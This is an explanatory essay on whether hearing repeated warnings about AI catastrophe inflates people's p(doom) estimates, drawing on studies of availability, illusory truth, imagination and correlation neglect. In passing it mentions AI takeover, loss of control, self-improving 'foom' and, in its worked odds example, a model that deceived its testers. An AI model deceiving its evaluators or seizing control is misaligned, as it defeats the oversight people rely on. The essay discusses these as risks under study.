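# Does hearing about AI catastrophe often inflate estimates of it, and how can that bias be corrected?

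## What is being estimated, and what would inflation mean?

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. These estimates vary widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Many people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, give 10% or more. Critics suspect that constant talk of doom has pushed these numbers up. Their claim is about how people form estimates, so one can examine it without first deciding how large the risk is.

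The number reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned in a public post that accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), backed Coxon, replying that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", as quoted in Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*. Hubinger put the chance at over 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The news site GDN Online also reported that Hubinger considered the risk from existing models low.

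Objections came quickly. Amanda Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign". On this view, there is no agreed method for calculating p(doom) and no data to feed into one, so people rely on the speaker's reputation instead. The engineer Jake Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that the public hears "10%" from an alignment lead and assumes it is an expert estimate, although no field has a track record of predicting AI-caused extinction. Gold wants researchers to warn people without giving a number. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked what a sensible estimate would look like and pointed out that people also make predictions for small talk, attention and reputation. Bryan Cantrill (2026), in *The contagion of fear*, described a university prank in which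 Cantrill and some friends falsely announced to a packed computer lab that a virus was spreading through the machines. Students screamed, yanked out cables and ran from the room, and the pranksters could not stop the panic.

Shendruk and Gold make a different complaint from Cantrill's. They object that Hubinger's number has no basis, which would be equally true if nobody had heard it, and a baseless number can also be too low. Only Cantrill alleges inflation, since his story is about fear that grows by spreading.

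People who give high figures concede much of the first complaint. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own range is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that "we all die" at about 50% but disclaims any precision; he uses the figure to express how many basic disputes remain open. Gold, in turn, grants that putting probabilities on uncertain beliefs can help people compare and revise their views. Both sides therefore agree that nobody has measured the probability, but they disagree about whether an unmeasured number is worth stating.

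### Which disaster, by when, and on what condition

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. Some people mean that every human dies, while some studies use a threshold of at least 10% of humanity dying. Others include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose for good the power to decide their own future. People also differ in which causes they count. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) separates misuse of AI by humans, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power among a few people, which can overlap. Someone who counts an engineered pandemic made with AI help will report a higher estimate than someone who counts only AI systems acting on their own. Even a single phrase can cover more than one outcome. Newport quotes another Anthropic employee, Samuel Marks, on "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and a listener cannot tell how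 much the words in parentheses add to the estimate.

Some relations between the probabilities of these events hold whatever one believes about AI. Extinction cannot be more likely than the death of at least 10% of humanity, because it includes it. An event is also at least as likely to happen by a later deadline as by an earlier one. Disempowerment has no fixed place in this ordering, because an AI system could take control without killing a tenth of humanity, and an AI-assisted pandemic could kill a tenth and leave the survivors in charge.

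Estimates also depend on what people do about the risk. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher on OpenAI's board, spoke of "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". That estimate applies only if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. Suppose someone accepts that 50%, thinks careful development would cut it to 5%, and considers the two paths equally likely. Their overall figure is 27.5%. The press could report any of these three numbers as that person's p(doom).

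The table lists five recent statements. The figure from Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, comes from a post that *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes at length. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his remark at a Washington summit in September 2025, according to The Observer's *The doomsday mirage* (2026).

| Person | Event | Deadline | Condition | Figure | Source |
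| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | A decade, so about 2036 | None stated | Over 10% | Newport |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% | Axios |
| Shlegeris | AI misalignment ends normal life, through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war | A year, so about November 2027 | None stated | About 20% | Wennerberg |
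| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None for the deaths; human choices over the next 2 to 10 years decide it | None stated | About 50% | Irving |
| Christiano | AI takeover | None stated | Developers build AI as fast as they can | About 50% | Wilkins |

Hubinger's 10% and Shlegeris's 20% cover different periods and different events. Spread evenly, Hubinger's 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, while Shlegeris's 20% is for the next year. But Shlegeris's event is far broader, since it includes wars and released bioweapons that most people would survive, so one person could consistently hold both views. Amodei's 25% is compatible with almost any extinction estimate up to 25%, because only he knows what "really, really badly" covers.

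Press accounts tend to omit these details. Shendruk lists Amodei at 10–25%, Elon Musk at 10–30% and the author Eliezer Yudkowsky at over 95% in a single column. Shendruk also gives Hubinger's deadline as 2030, which shortens the period for that risk from ten years to about four. The chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, which accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith, does include a caution that conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom vary between estimates.

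### Foom

Much of the worry rests on one mechanism, an intelligence explosion (or "foom" in slang), in which AI capability rises very fast because AI improves AI. In this scenario, AI systems become good enough at AI research to produce better systems, which do the research faster still, until the loop outpaces people's ability to notice a fault and fix it. Hubinger had a similar concern, that AI might soon develop and improve itself to the point of posing an existential risk.

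How fast AI must improve to count as foom is a matter of degree. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "superhuman gap" for how long AI takes to get from handling nine in ten knowledge-work jobs to clearly outthinking the most brilliant people in nine in ten fields. He gives a 25% chance that the gap lasts less than one year, a 50% chance of less than four years, and a 75% chance of less than ten.

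Foom and doom are separate events, though, and p(doom) combines them:

P(doom) = P(foom) × P(doom if foom) + P(no foom) × P(doom if no foom)

Suppose someone puts the chance of foom at 25%, which is Alexander's figure for a gap under a year. If they put the chance of doom at 40% with foom and 4% without it (both invented numbers), their p(doom) is 10% plus 3%, or 13%. Raising the chance of foom to 50% brings their p(doom) to 22%, even though their view of how dangerous each path is hasn't changed. Talk that makes fast self-improvement feel inevitable could therefore raise p(doom) even if nobody mentions extinction.

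### Odds, evidence and inflation

To say that exposure has inflated an estimate, we need some idea of how far the evidence should have moved it. This is easier to see with odds. A probability of 5% means 1 chance for and 19 against, or odds of 1:19. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the old odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds.

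Suppose a reader gives some AI catastrophe a 5% probability and then learns that a model deceived its testers. She judges this result twice as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that isn't, so her odds go from 1:19 to 2:19, or about 9.5%. Over the next month she reads about the same result in ten more articles, none of which adds a fact or an argument. Given what she already knows, those articles are about equally likely in either world, so their likelihood ratio is about 1 and her estimate should stay at about 9.5%. If she ends the month at 20%, she has treated the repeats as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.4.

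Those extra 10.5 points are inflation, which is the part of an estimate that comes from hearing a claim more often without gaining evidence for it. She also got the first 4.5 points by listening, but they count as learning because she gained evidence.

A person's estimate depends as much on their starting point as on the evidence they see. A commenter on the forum post *AI Might Kill Everyone* reasoned from how long mammal species usually last, and from human resilience, to an extinction risk of about 1 in 10 million over ten years. Moving from that estimate to 10% would take evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of over a million. Two people who start far apart could therefore agree about every piece of news and still end up far apart, without either of them inflating the risk.

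The September dispute shows how hard it is to separate learning from inflation in practice. Hubinger's post was news to anyone who didn't know that senior staff at an AI lab feared extinction. How much it should have raised their estimate depends on how likely such staff would be to have that fear even if the risk were small. If alignment jobs mostly attract people who already fear AI, that is quite likely, and the post is weak evidence. Someone who had known Hinton's range for years learned less from the post, but may have seen the claim fifty times that week. Nathan Lambert, on the blog Interconnects, argued that it spread so widely partly because "fear sells". But there had also been real news, including an AI-powered hack of the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Harford suggests the hack as one reason the post drew such a strong reaction. Someone whose estimate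 rose that month could have been responding to the hack, the repetition, or both.

Careless reporting can also make one warning look like two. Wennerberg attributes a sentence giving a 20% estimate to Shlegeris, but Wilkins attributes almost the same sentence to Christiano. Wennerberg is probably right, since he wrote days earlier and also describes a journalist's reply to Shlegeris's post. Anyone who read both articles could easily have counted two experts at 20%.

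An estimate can be too high for reasons unrelated to exposure. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the researcher Ben Garfinkel observed that the community tends to be more concerned about risks that are harder to analyse. He argued that when people first hear of a murky danger, it can be reasonable for them to assign something like a 10% chance that it leads by default to an existentially bad outcome. A person can therefore arrive at that figure before any repetition. Repetition can also inflate an estimate that is still too low. For example, the evidence might support 30% when repetition has moved someone from 5% to 10%.

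### Why no outcome can settle it

Ordinary forecasts can be scored by waiting to see whether they come true. Harford describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock made experts accountable in this way, by tying each forecast to an objective measure and a deadline. If a forecast that all humans will die came true, nobody would be left to score it, and Harford remarks that "set a deadline and wait" is "not wholly satisfactory" in this case.

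Humanity's survival is only weak evidence that a forecast of extinction was too high. Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and another gave 1%. If humanity is still here then, the first will have given survival a 90% chance and the second 99%. The likelihood ratio in favour of the second is 1.1, so an observer who had trusted the two equally would then favour the second by about 52 to 48. Shlegeris's one-year figure is only slightly easier to test, because an ordinary year would favour a sceptic who gave 1% by a ratio of about 1.24.

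Valentine (2025) proposed a deadline anyway in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. The post suggests that people reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels basically like 2025, though Valentine admits to not knowing how to define that precisely. The proposal would identify people who keep expecting rapid change that never arrives, but it would reveal little about whether rapid change would end in disaster. The condition already looks unlikely to hold, given the past year's leaps in autonomy and hacking ability that Axios describes.

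That leaves indirect tests. Researchers can randomly assign people to see a claim once or repeatedly. Because the content stays the same, any difference between the groups comes from the repetition. But an hour in an experiment is not much like ten years in a community. Researchers can also compare groups who hear a lot about AI risk with groups who hear little, including the expert panels and generalist forecasters in forecasting tournaments. But people who hear a lot about AI risk may know more, or may have joined the conversation because they were already worried.

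Near-term forecasts can be checked against what happens. If people with a high p(doom) also keep overestimating how fast AI will improve or how much damage it will do by next year, that is a reason to adjust their longer-range estimates downward, though a good record on small questions may not carry over to extinction. Similarly, AIRO is a project in which AI systems forecast AI-caused losses of many sizes, and Harford argues that people can observe the smaller losses, which may be informative about the larger ones.

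Researchers can check whether estimates are consistent without waiting to see what happens. They can ask the same people about the same event in different words, or about extinction and the death of 10% of humanity side by side, and see whether the answers contradict each other. If someone gives 5% under one wording and 15% under another that means the same thing, at least one answer is wrong, but the mismatch alone doesn't show which.

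## How can hearing of a danger often make it seem likelier?

Hearing about a danger could raise someone's estimate of it without giving them any new evidence. Psychologists have studied at least four ways this might happen. Examples of the danger come to mind more easily. Statements about it become familiar, and familiar statements feel truer. A disaster that someone has pictured before is easier to picture again. Repeated warnings may also raise a person's sense of risk directly, at least for a while. The experiments used causes of death, trivia, plans for the coming month and an energy drink. They can show how inflation might work, but can't show how much of anyone's p(doom) is due to inflation.

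### What comes to mind

The availability heuristic is judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. It usually works, because common things are generally easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to find. For instance, words that start with K come to mind more readily than words with K as the third letter, so people who judge by ease of recall will tend to overestimate how common the first group is. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described the heuristic in *Availability* and tested it in experiments with 877 participants, finding biases in judgments about classes of words, numbers of combinations and how often an event had been repeated.

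News coverage could distort people's sense of danger in the same way. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked 74 people in Oregon to estimate how many Americans die each year from each of about 40 causes. For scale, the researchers told some participants that motor vehicle accidents kill 50,000 people a year and the rest that electrocution kills 1,000. The guesses generally rose with the true numbers, but many were far off. Participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed 15 times as many. They thought floods killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed nine times as many. The typical guess was higher for homicide than for suicide, but suicide was more common.

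The local newspaper's coverage was similarly lopsided. Lichtenstein and colleagues went through 184 days of the Eugene Register-Guard from 1975 and counted 278 reported deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide, and none from diabetes, breast cancer or tuberculosis. They then tried to predict which causes people would overestimate, using eight measures that included personal experience and how many people a single incident tends to kill. The number of deaths reported in the newspaper was the best single predictor of the errors in people's estimates.

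People also overestimated rare causes of death in general and underestimated common ones, an error that had little to do with publicity. Whooping cough killed about 15 Americans a year and the newspaper reported no deaths from it, yet the typical guess was 171 in one group and 51 in the other. An estimate of a rare event can therefore be several times too high even when the media don't cover it.

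For decades textbooks repeated the conclusion that media coverage distorts people's estimates of risk, and almost all the evidence came from this one study. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, looked for replications and found two that measured both people's guesses and media coverage, one in Germany with 45 participants and one in Switzerland with 85. In all three datasets, the media gave dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and tornadoes, more coverage than their true frequency warranted. But people overestimated the dramatic causes relative to the undramatic ones only in the original American data. When Pachur pooled the three datasets, the results were about seven times as probable if drama made no difference to people's guesses as if it did.

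In all three countries, people's guesses were predicted by how many deaths from each cause they could recall among those they knew. Media coverage did not reliably improve the predictions once the analysis accounted for these recalled deaths and the true death rates. Pachur concludes that people judge by what comes to mind, but discount examples they know only from the media. The analysis compares how people rank the causes on average, so it could miss errors in the size of the guesses. Pachur also accepts that coverage may still affect how worried people feel.

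This result weakens but doesn't refute the simplest charge against p(doom) estimates, that people think AI disasters are likely because they hear about them all day. People seem to trust examples from their own acquaintance most, such as an uncle or a neighbour who died of heart disease, but nobody knows anyone who died in a human extinction. Without such examples, they might discount second-hand talk and keep their original estimate, or they might rely on it for lack of anything better. People who work in AI safety also have many friends and colleagues who expect a catastrophe. A friend's worry is not an instance of the disaster, but it may influence them more than a newspaper does.

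Memory can also affect how people act on a probability they already know. In *Exaggerated Risk*, Kusev, van Schaik and colleagues (2009) offered 60 students a long series of choices between a certain outcome and a risky one. Some students chose between, say, paying £20 for insurance and running a 1% chance of losing luggage worth £400. Others saw the same sums as a plain gamble. As the stated chance of a loss rose, the share of cautious choices fell from 90% to 17% among those who saw gambles, but only from 100% to 60% among those who saw insurance. People may simply like insurance, but after further experiments Kusev and colleagues attributed the extra caution to how easily people could remember such events. Everyone was told the exact probability, so the difference was in how much weight they gave it. Constant talk of AI catastrophe could likewise make people more frightened, and lead them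 to act on the fear, without raising their p(doom).

### What sounds familiar

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to rate a statement as truer after meeting it before. Lynn Hasher and colleagues first reported it in 1977, in an experiment that *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) describes. Participants judged plausible statements, such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals", in three separate sessions. Some statements were repeated in every session and the rest were new. Ratings of the repeated statements rose from session to session, as much for the false ones as for the true ones. A later meta-analysis of many such experiments put the average effect at d = 0.53, meaning that people rated repeated statements about half a standard deviation truer than new ones. Psychologists count this as a medium-sized effect.

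The usual explanation is that a sentence is easier to process the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. This habit is sensible where most of what people hear is correct, because true statements then get repeated more often than false ones, and hearing a claim again is weak evidence for it, with a likelihood ratio slightly above 1. The habit inflates estimates when the repeats add no new evidence, for instance when they all go back to one source but the listener counts each of them separately, an error called correlation neglect.

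Most experiments on this effect had shown each statement at most three times, so Hassan and Barber tested many more exposures. They showed people obscure but true trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and asked how interesting each item was. A week later, the same people rated how truthful those statements and some new ones were, on a scale from 1 to 6. The table gives the average ratings.

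| Times shown a week earlier | Experiment 1 (51 people) | Experiment 2 (57 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | |
| 5 | 4.49 | |
| 7 | 4.49 | |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | | 4.72 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

In the second experiment, a single earlier exposure added 0.62 points. The next eight exposures together added 0.52, and the 18 after that added 0.09, too little to distinguish from chance. Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning that it keeps rising but each further exposure adds less.

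If claims about AI follow the same curve as trivia statements, most of the inflation happens early. Hearing a thousand times that AI could kill everyone would make it seem barely likelier than hearing it thirty times, but either would make it seem much likelier than never hearing it. Coxon's resignation post would then have moved newcomers more than it moved regular readers of AI safety forums. This fits poorly with the idea that a community's estimates keep rising because its members keep talking. But such a community also keeps producing new arguments and scenarios, and each might get its own boost when first repeated, though the trivia experiments did not test this possibility.

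Repetition seems to make even far-fetched claims more believable. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which it raised the truth ratings of highly implausible statements, including "The earth is a perfect square", and of statements that contradicted what the participants already knew. A true-or-false quiz can easily miss this effect, because someone whose confidence in an absurd claim goes from 1% to 2% will mark it false both times. A shift of that size would matter in the argument about AI, where people disagree over whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%.

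The effect still appears when researchers tell people that the source is unreliable, and when the statement originally came with words that cast doubt on it. Judging whether a statement is true when first encountering it weakens the effect, at least for people who know enough to check it. This protection is probably weaker for p(doom), because nobody can look up whether AI will cause human extinction the way they can look up whether the zipper was invented in Norway.

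Repetition can also lower belief in a claim. Hassan and Barber describe a study by Koch and Zerback in which people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared in it one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable in itself, but it also made readers suspect that the speaker was trying to persuade them, which lowered their belief. Warnings about AI often come from people who obviously want to persuade, including the heads of companies that sell it, so some listeners may well react the same way.

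### Is a higher rating a belief?

A good objection to applying any of this to p(doom) is that a participant who rates a trivia item 4.3 instead of 3.8 may not have come to believe anything. Mikell and Powell (2022) explain why in *Does mere exposure to ideas encourage belief in them?* On the usual account, a person who reads a false statement stores a trace of it but draws no conclusions from it. The trace produces a feeling of familiarity, which nudges the rating, only when an experimenter shows the statement again and asks for one. This differs from a real belief, which people act on and infer other things from. If the usual account is right, there would be almost no effect outside the laboratory.

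Mikell and Powell tested this by asking about statements that people had not seen before. They wrote 24 pairs in which the first statement was false and implied that the second was either true or false. For example, the claim that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903 implies that it took place during both world wars. In another pair, the false claim that no American astronauts have died since the Challenger explosion of 1986 contradicts the true statement that the space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas in 2003. If only familiarity mattered, seeing the astronaut claim could only make the Columbia statement sound more familiar, and so truer. But if people had partly believed the claim, they should rate the Columbia statement as less true.

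Ratings moved in the implied direction. The effect was small in the first experiment, which analysed 378 people, most of whom saw the early statements in a true-or-false quiz. Those people might have been trying to stay consistent with their quiz answers, so in a second experiment, with 286 people, Mikell and Powell asked only how interesting the early statements were. The effect was about twice as large. The researchers admit that participants may have remembered the claims but forgotten their source, or guessed the purpose of the study. Still, the results are evidence against the view that exposure creates only a feeling of familiarity.

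"AI could kill us all" is a claim about what is possible, so a person can go from doubting it to accepting it fully and still put the chance at one in a thousand. Because none of these experiments measured probability estimates, we can't convert half a point on a six-point scale into percentage points of p(doom).

### What one has pictured before

Research on imagination is closer to forecasting, because participants report how strongly they believe that something will happen. Several older studies, including one by Carroll from 1978, found that people think an event more likely after vividly imagining it. *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, by Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau, examines when imagining an event has this effect.

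In their first experiment, 32 young adults chose events from a list of everyday activities, such as going for a bike ride or visiting a museum. Each picked five that could plausibly happen to them in the next month and five that were implausible given their plans and habits. They then imagined each event for 15 seconds, rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed it would happen, and went through the whole set twice more. The scenes became more detailed and came to mind faster, but belief that the events would happen did not change. For the plausible events, the data were about 11 times as probable if repetition had no effect on belief as if it had one. For the implausible events, they were about 7 times as probable.

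In the second experiment, 69 people came up with five events that they felt certain would happen within a month and five that they were unsure about. Belief in the certain events again did not change. Belief in the uncertain events rose, and by the third round the odds of choosing a higher point on the scale were 75% greater than in the first, which does not mean that people thought the events 75% likelier. When Garcia Jimenez and colleagues took account of how easy the scene was to imagine, or how detailed it was, the effect of repetition disappeared. This suggests that repetition raises belief by making the scene easier to picture and more detailed.

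Garcia Jimenez and colleagues propose that people first check an imagined event against what they know about their own lives. If that knowledge gives a clear answer, they rely on it. If it doesn't, they fall back on less definite cues such as ease. In the trivia experiments, by contrast, repetition affected even absurd statements. The researchers suggest that people think harder about their own future than about trivia, so ease influences them less. They also note that statements people know to be false still look false after repetition, but less so.

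For most people, an AI catastrophe is one of the uncertain events. Everyday experience gives them no clear evidence for or against it, and there is no past case to compare it with. Many people who give high estimates call them guesses. People in that position have little to weigh against how easily a runaway AI comes to mind, and anyone who follows the debate will have imagined one many times. If the pattern carries over, repeated imagining should hardly change the estimate of Yampolskiy, who is already at 99.99%, or of someone convinced that no machine could ever threaten humanity. It should mostly affect people in between, and mainly those without worked-out reasons for their number. Someone who says 10% as a guess would be more susceptible than someone who reached the same number after years of study.

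However, this experiment is weak evidence that the change is a bias, because the participants imagined things that were partly up to them. Someone who isn't sure about going to the cinema on Friday, and pictures it three times, may start to want to go. Their belief that they will go should then rise, because it has become more likely. Picturing human extinction doesn't make it more likely. The experiment shows that repeated imagining changes belief, but some of that change may have been accurate.

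Adding detail to a scene also makes it easier to picture, even though each added detail makes the story less probable. Overlooking this drop in probability is called the conjunction fallacy.

### When the warnings keep coming

So far repetition has mostly raised belief or left it unchanged, but an experiment on product warnings found that enough repetition can lower it. In *Inverted U-shaped model* (Lu, Xie and Liu, 2015), 138 students at Peking University read 60 short messages in the style of a Chinese microblog. Depending on the group, 3, 9, 15, 21 or 30 of the messages reported, in three nearly identical versions, that an energy drink called "Brand R" contained illegal additives. The rest were about other things. Afterwards the students rated from 0 to 100 how likely the drink was to harm them, how serious the harm would be and how worried they were, and the researchers averaged the three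 answers.

Perceived risk was 55 among students who had seen the report 3 times and 69 among those who had seen it 9 times. It was about the same at 15 and 21 repetitions (68 and 67) but dropped to 52 at 30, when half of everything the students read was about the additives. Lu and colleagues think early repetition makes a risk easier to recall and more credible, but that people later get used to the message or begin to resent it. They did not measure either process.

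One reason for caution is that each group had only about 28 people. No group saw the report only once or not at all, so the experiment doesn't show what the first few exposures did. The score also combines likelihood with seriousness and worry. The curve would look much the same if only the students' worry had risen and fallen, so their estimate of the probability might not have changed.

Two conference posters from William Paterson University describe attempts to repeat the finding, with different results. Mahida, Shoaib and Obrecht (2017), in *Risk Salience Moderates the Relationship Between over Repetition of Risky Information*, reported a similar trend, with perceived risk rising and then falling, but called their results preliminary. Mahida and Obrecht, in *Frequency of repetition affects risk salience but not risk perception*, gave 357 undergraduates 3 to 30 statements about the dangers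 of Red Bull. After excluding people who had rushed or missed the message, they found no effect on perceived risk. The number of repetitions did affect how much the statements stood out. Few participants drank Red Bull, which may be why they were indifferent to the warnings.

The decline at high doses therefore rests on one modest experiment with a poor record of replication. The rise at lower doses isn't secure either, since Mahida and Obrecht did not find it. Their result shows that a danger can take up more of a person's attention without seeming more probable, a distinction that critics of p(doom) tend to miss. In the trivia study by Hassan and Barber, ratings levelled off after 9 exposures but did not fall, even at 27. Trivia is neither frightening nor meant to persuade, so people had little to get used to or resent. If the decline is real, it probably depends on one of those reactions.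 In that case, people who have heard about AI doom every working day for ten years could have become less alarmed than the evidence warrants.

### Noticing it in oneself

Someone with a high p(doom) is badly placed to know whether repetition has swayed them, even if they have thought about the arguments and believe it hasn't. In *People underestimate the influence of repetition on truth judgments*, Mattavelli, Béna and colleagues (2023) described an illusory truth experiment to people and asked them to predict how many of the repeated statements and how many of the new ones they would call true, and how many another participant would. In the largest of their three experiments, 203 people made these predictions and then took part in a real version two days later.

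Repetition affected participants more than they had expected. Only 45% had predicted that it would make them more likely to call a statement true, while 37% expected no effect and 18% expected the reverse. They thought other people would be more susceptible, though they underestimated the effect on others too. The researchers also analyzed all 463 participants across the three experiments, using only each person's first prediction. On average, people expected repetition to raise their own rate of "true" answers by 4 percentage points and someone else's by 13. The gap between self and others was less clear in the two smaller experiments, where it fell just short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

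People's predictions of how strongly repetition would affect them were almost unrelated to how strongly it did, with a correlation of 0.05. A forecaster who says "I'm immune to the hype" therefore gives very little information about whether that's true, and the same goes for one who says "I've probably been influenced, so I've knocked a few points off".

Warning people about a bias reduced it only partly, or not at all, in these experiments. Mattavelli and colleagues cite experiments in which explicit warnings reduced the illusory truth effect but didn't remove it. Lichtenstein and colleagues found no benefit for judgments about causes of death. They told 30 students that publicity and vivid memories distort such judgments and asked them to resist the distortion, but these students did no better than 22 who received no warning. In a second attempt, the researchers showed students earlier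 participants' wrong answers and asked for improvements. On average, 54% of the answers from students who had read about the causes of error were closer to the truth, compared with 52% from students who had not. People can know that publicity distorts judgment without knowing which of their estimates are too high, or by how much.

Repetition also makes reassuring claims sound truer, so all this applies equally to people who think the danger is small. Hassan and Barber give the example of two American television hosts in early 2020. Tucker Carlson warned viewers from early February that COVID-19 could be a serious threat, while Sean Hannity told his until mid-March that it was no different from flu. An analysis of Fox News viewers aged 55 and over linked heavier viewing of Hannity relative to Carlson with more cases and deaths. This was not a controlled experiment, and the two hosts differed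 in what they said as well as in how often they said it. But a person who hears every week that AI doom is science fiction is no better at judging how that repetition affects them.

### From trivia to extinction

The results of these experiments are hard to apply to the argument about AI because the two differ in several ways, including time. Hassan and Barber's participants saw the statements within about an hour and rated them a week later. The students in Beijing read three pages and answered at once, and people in the imagination experiments finished in an hour and a half. A few illusory truth studies have left gaps of months. People in AI safety may have spent ten years with the idea, which is long enough for repetition to build up, but also for them to examine the arguments, hear objections and change their minds.

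Another difference is what people had at stake and what they knew. Participants had no reason to care how long a giraffe is pregnant, while many of those who give a p(doom) have built their careers around the question. Garcia Jimenez and colleagues' results also suggest that people rely less on ease when they have relevant knowledge of their own, but it is unclear whether expertise in AI counts. A researcher may know a lot about how models behave and still have nothing firm to go on when estimating the chance of extinction.

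Outside the laboratory, repeated claims also arrive mixed with real news, as they did in September 2026. The laboratory effect sizes don't transfer to p(doom) either. A shift of half a standard deviation makes sense when measured against the spread of people's ratings of trivia. But published values of p(doom) range from almost zero to 99.99%, so half a standard deviation would be an enormous change, and there is no reason to think a few repetitions could produce it.

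## When do many warnings add up to more than one?

Ten people warning about AI can be much stronger evidence than one, or no stronger at all, depending on whether they reached their views separately. Ten research teams that each ran their own test would provide far more evidence than ten articles about one test. Most warnings about AI fall in between, because the people who give them have read some of the same essays and talked to each other. Someone who misjudges this overlap will get the wrong estimate, even if repetition has no effect on how familiar or vivid the danger feels.

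### The same ten warnings can justify 3% or 54%

Suppose a reader gives some AI catastrophe a 2% chance, or odds of 1:49, and then hears ten warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the ten people worked independently, she should multiply her odds by 1.5 ten times, a factor of about 58, which takes her to 54%. If nine of them only repeat the first person's argument, she should multiply just once, which takes her to 3%.

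For cases in between, there is a formula for how many independent warnings a set of overlapping ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of warnings and ρ (rho) is the correlation between any two of them, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for exact copies. With ten warnings and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of warnings is 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Raising 1.5 to the power of 1.8 gives a factor of about 2.1, so the reader should end at 4%.

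| Correlation between warnings | Independent warnings they are worth | Reader's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 15% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 3% |

Even a slight overlap between warnings, a correlation of 0.1, lowers the estimate from 54% to 15%. Extra warnings also soon add little. At a correlation of 0.5, a thousand warnings count as just under two independent ones, and the reader's estimate should still be about 4%.

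The correlation in this formula is between people's errors, which is easy to confuse with agreement between their conclusions. Ten accurate thermometers in a room all show the same temperature, and that's no reason to discount them. But if the factory had set them all two degrees too high, averaging their readings would not remove the error. Similarly, ten researchers might all call AI dangerous because it is. The correlation depends on whether, if one of them is wrong, the others are probably wrong for the same reason.

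Estimates based on the same argument aren't perfectly correlated. Ten people who studied the argument had ten chances to find a mistake in it, so their agreement is some evidence that it is sound, provided they would have spoken up if they had found one. Someone who believes the argument because a friend does hasn't checked it. These two kinds of believers are hard to tell apart because both give only a number, such as 10%.

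Nobody has measured the correlation between warnings about AI, so the formula can't produce a correct p(doom). It is also exact only if the warnings behave like measurements with bell-curve errors, and it treats them all as equally reliable. The same arithmetic applies to reassurance, so ten engineers who repeat one argument that AI is harmless provide little more evidence than one engineer would.

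### Counting one source several times

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) tested how common correlation neglect is by asking participants at the University of Bonn to guess how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced a noisy but unbiased estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw the first computer's estimate and reports from three intermediaries, who had each averaged that estimate with one from a different computer. The second group knew exactly how the reports came about, had a diagram of the process in front of them, and had practised calculating what an intermediary would report, so they had everything they needed to work out the original four estimates.

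In one round the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6 instead. Simply averaging those gives a higher figure, 9.88, because the first computer's 12 counts toward every report. The median answer was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second. The two groups differed in the predicted direction in all ten rounds, and in nine of them the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

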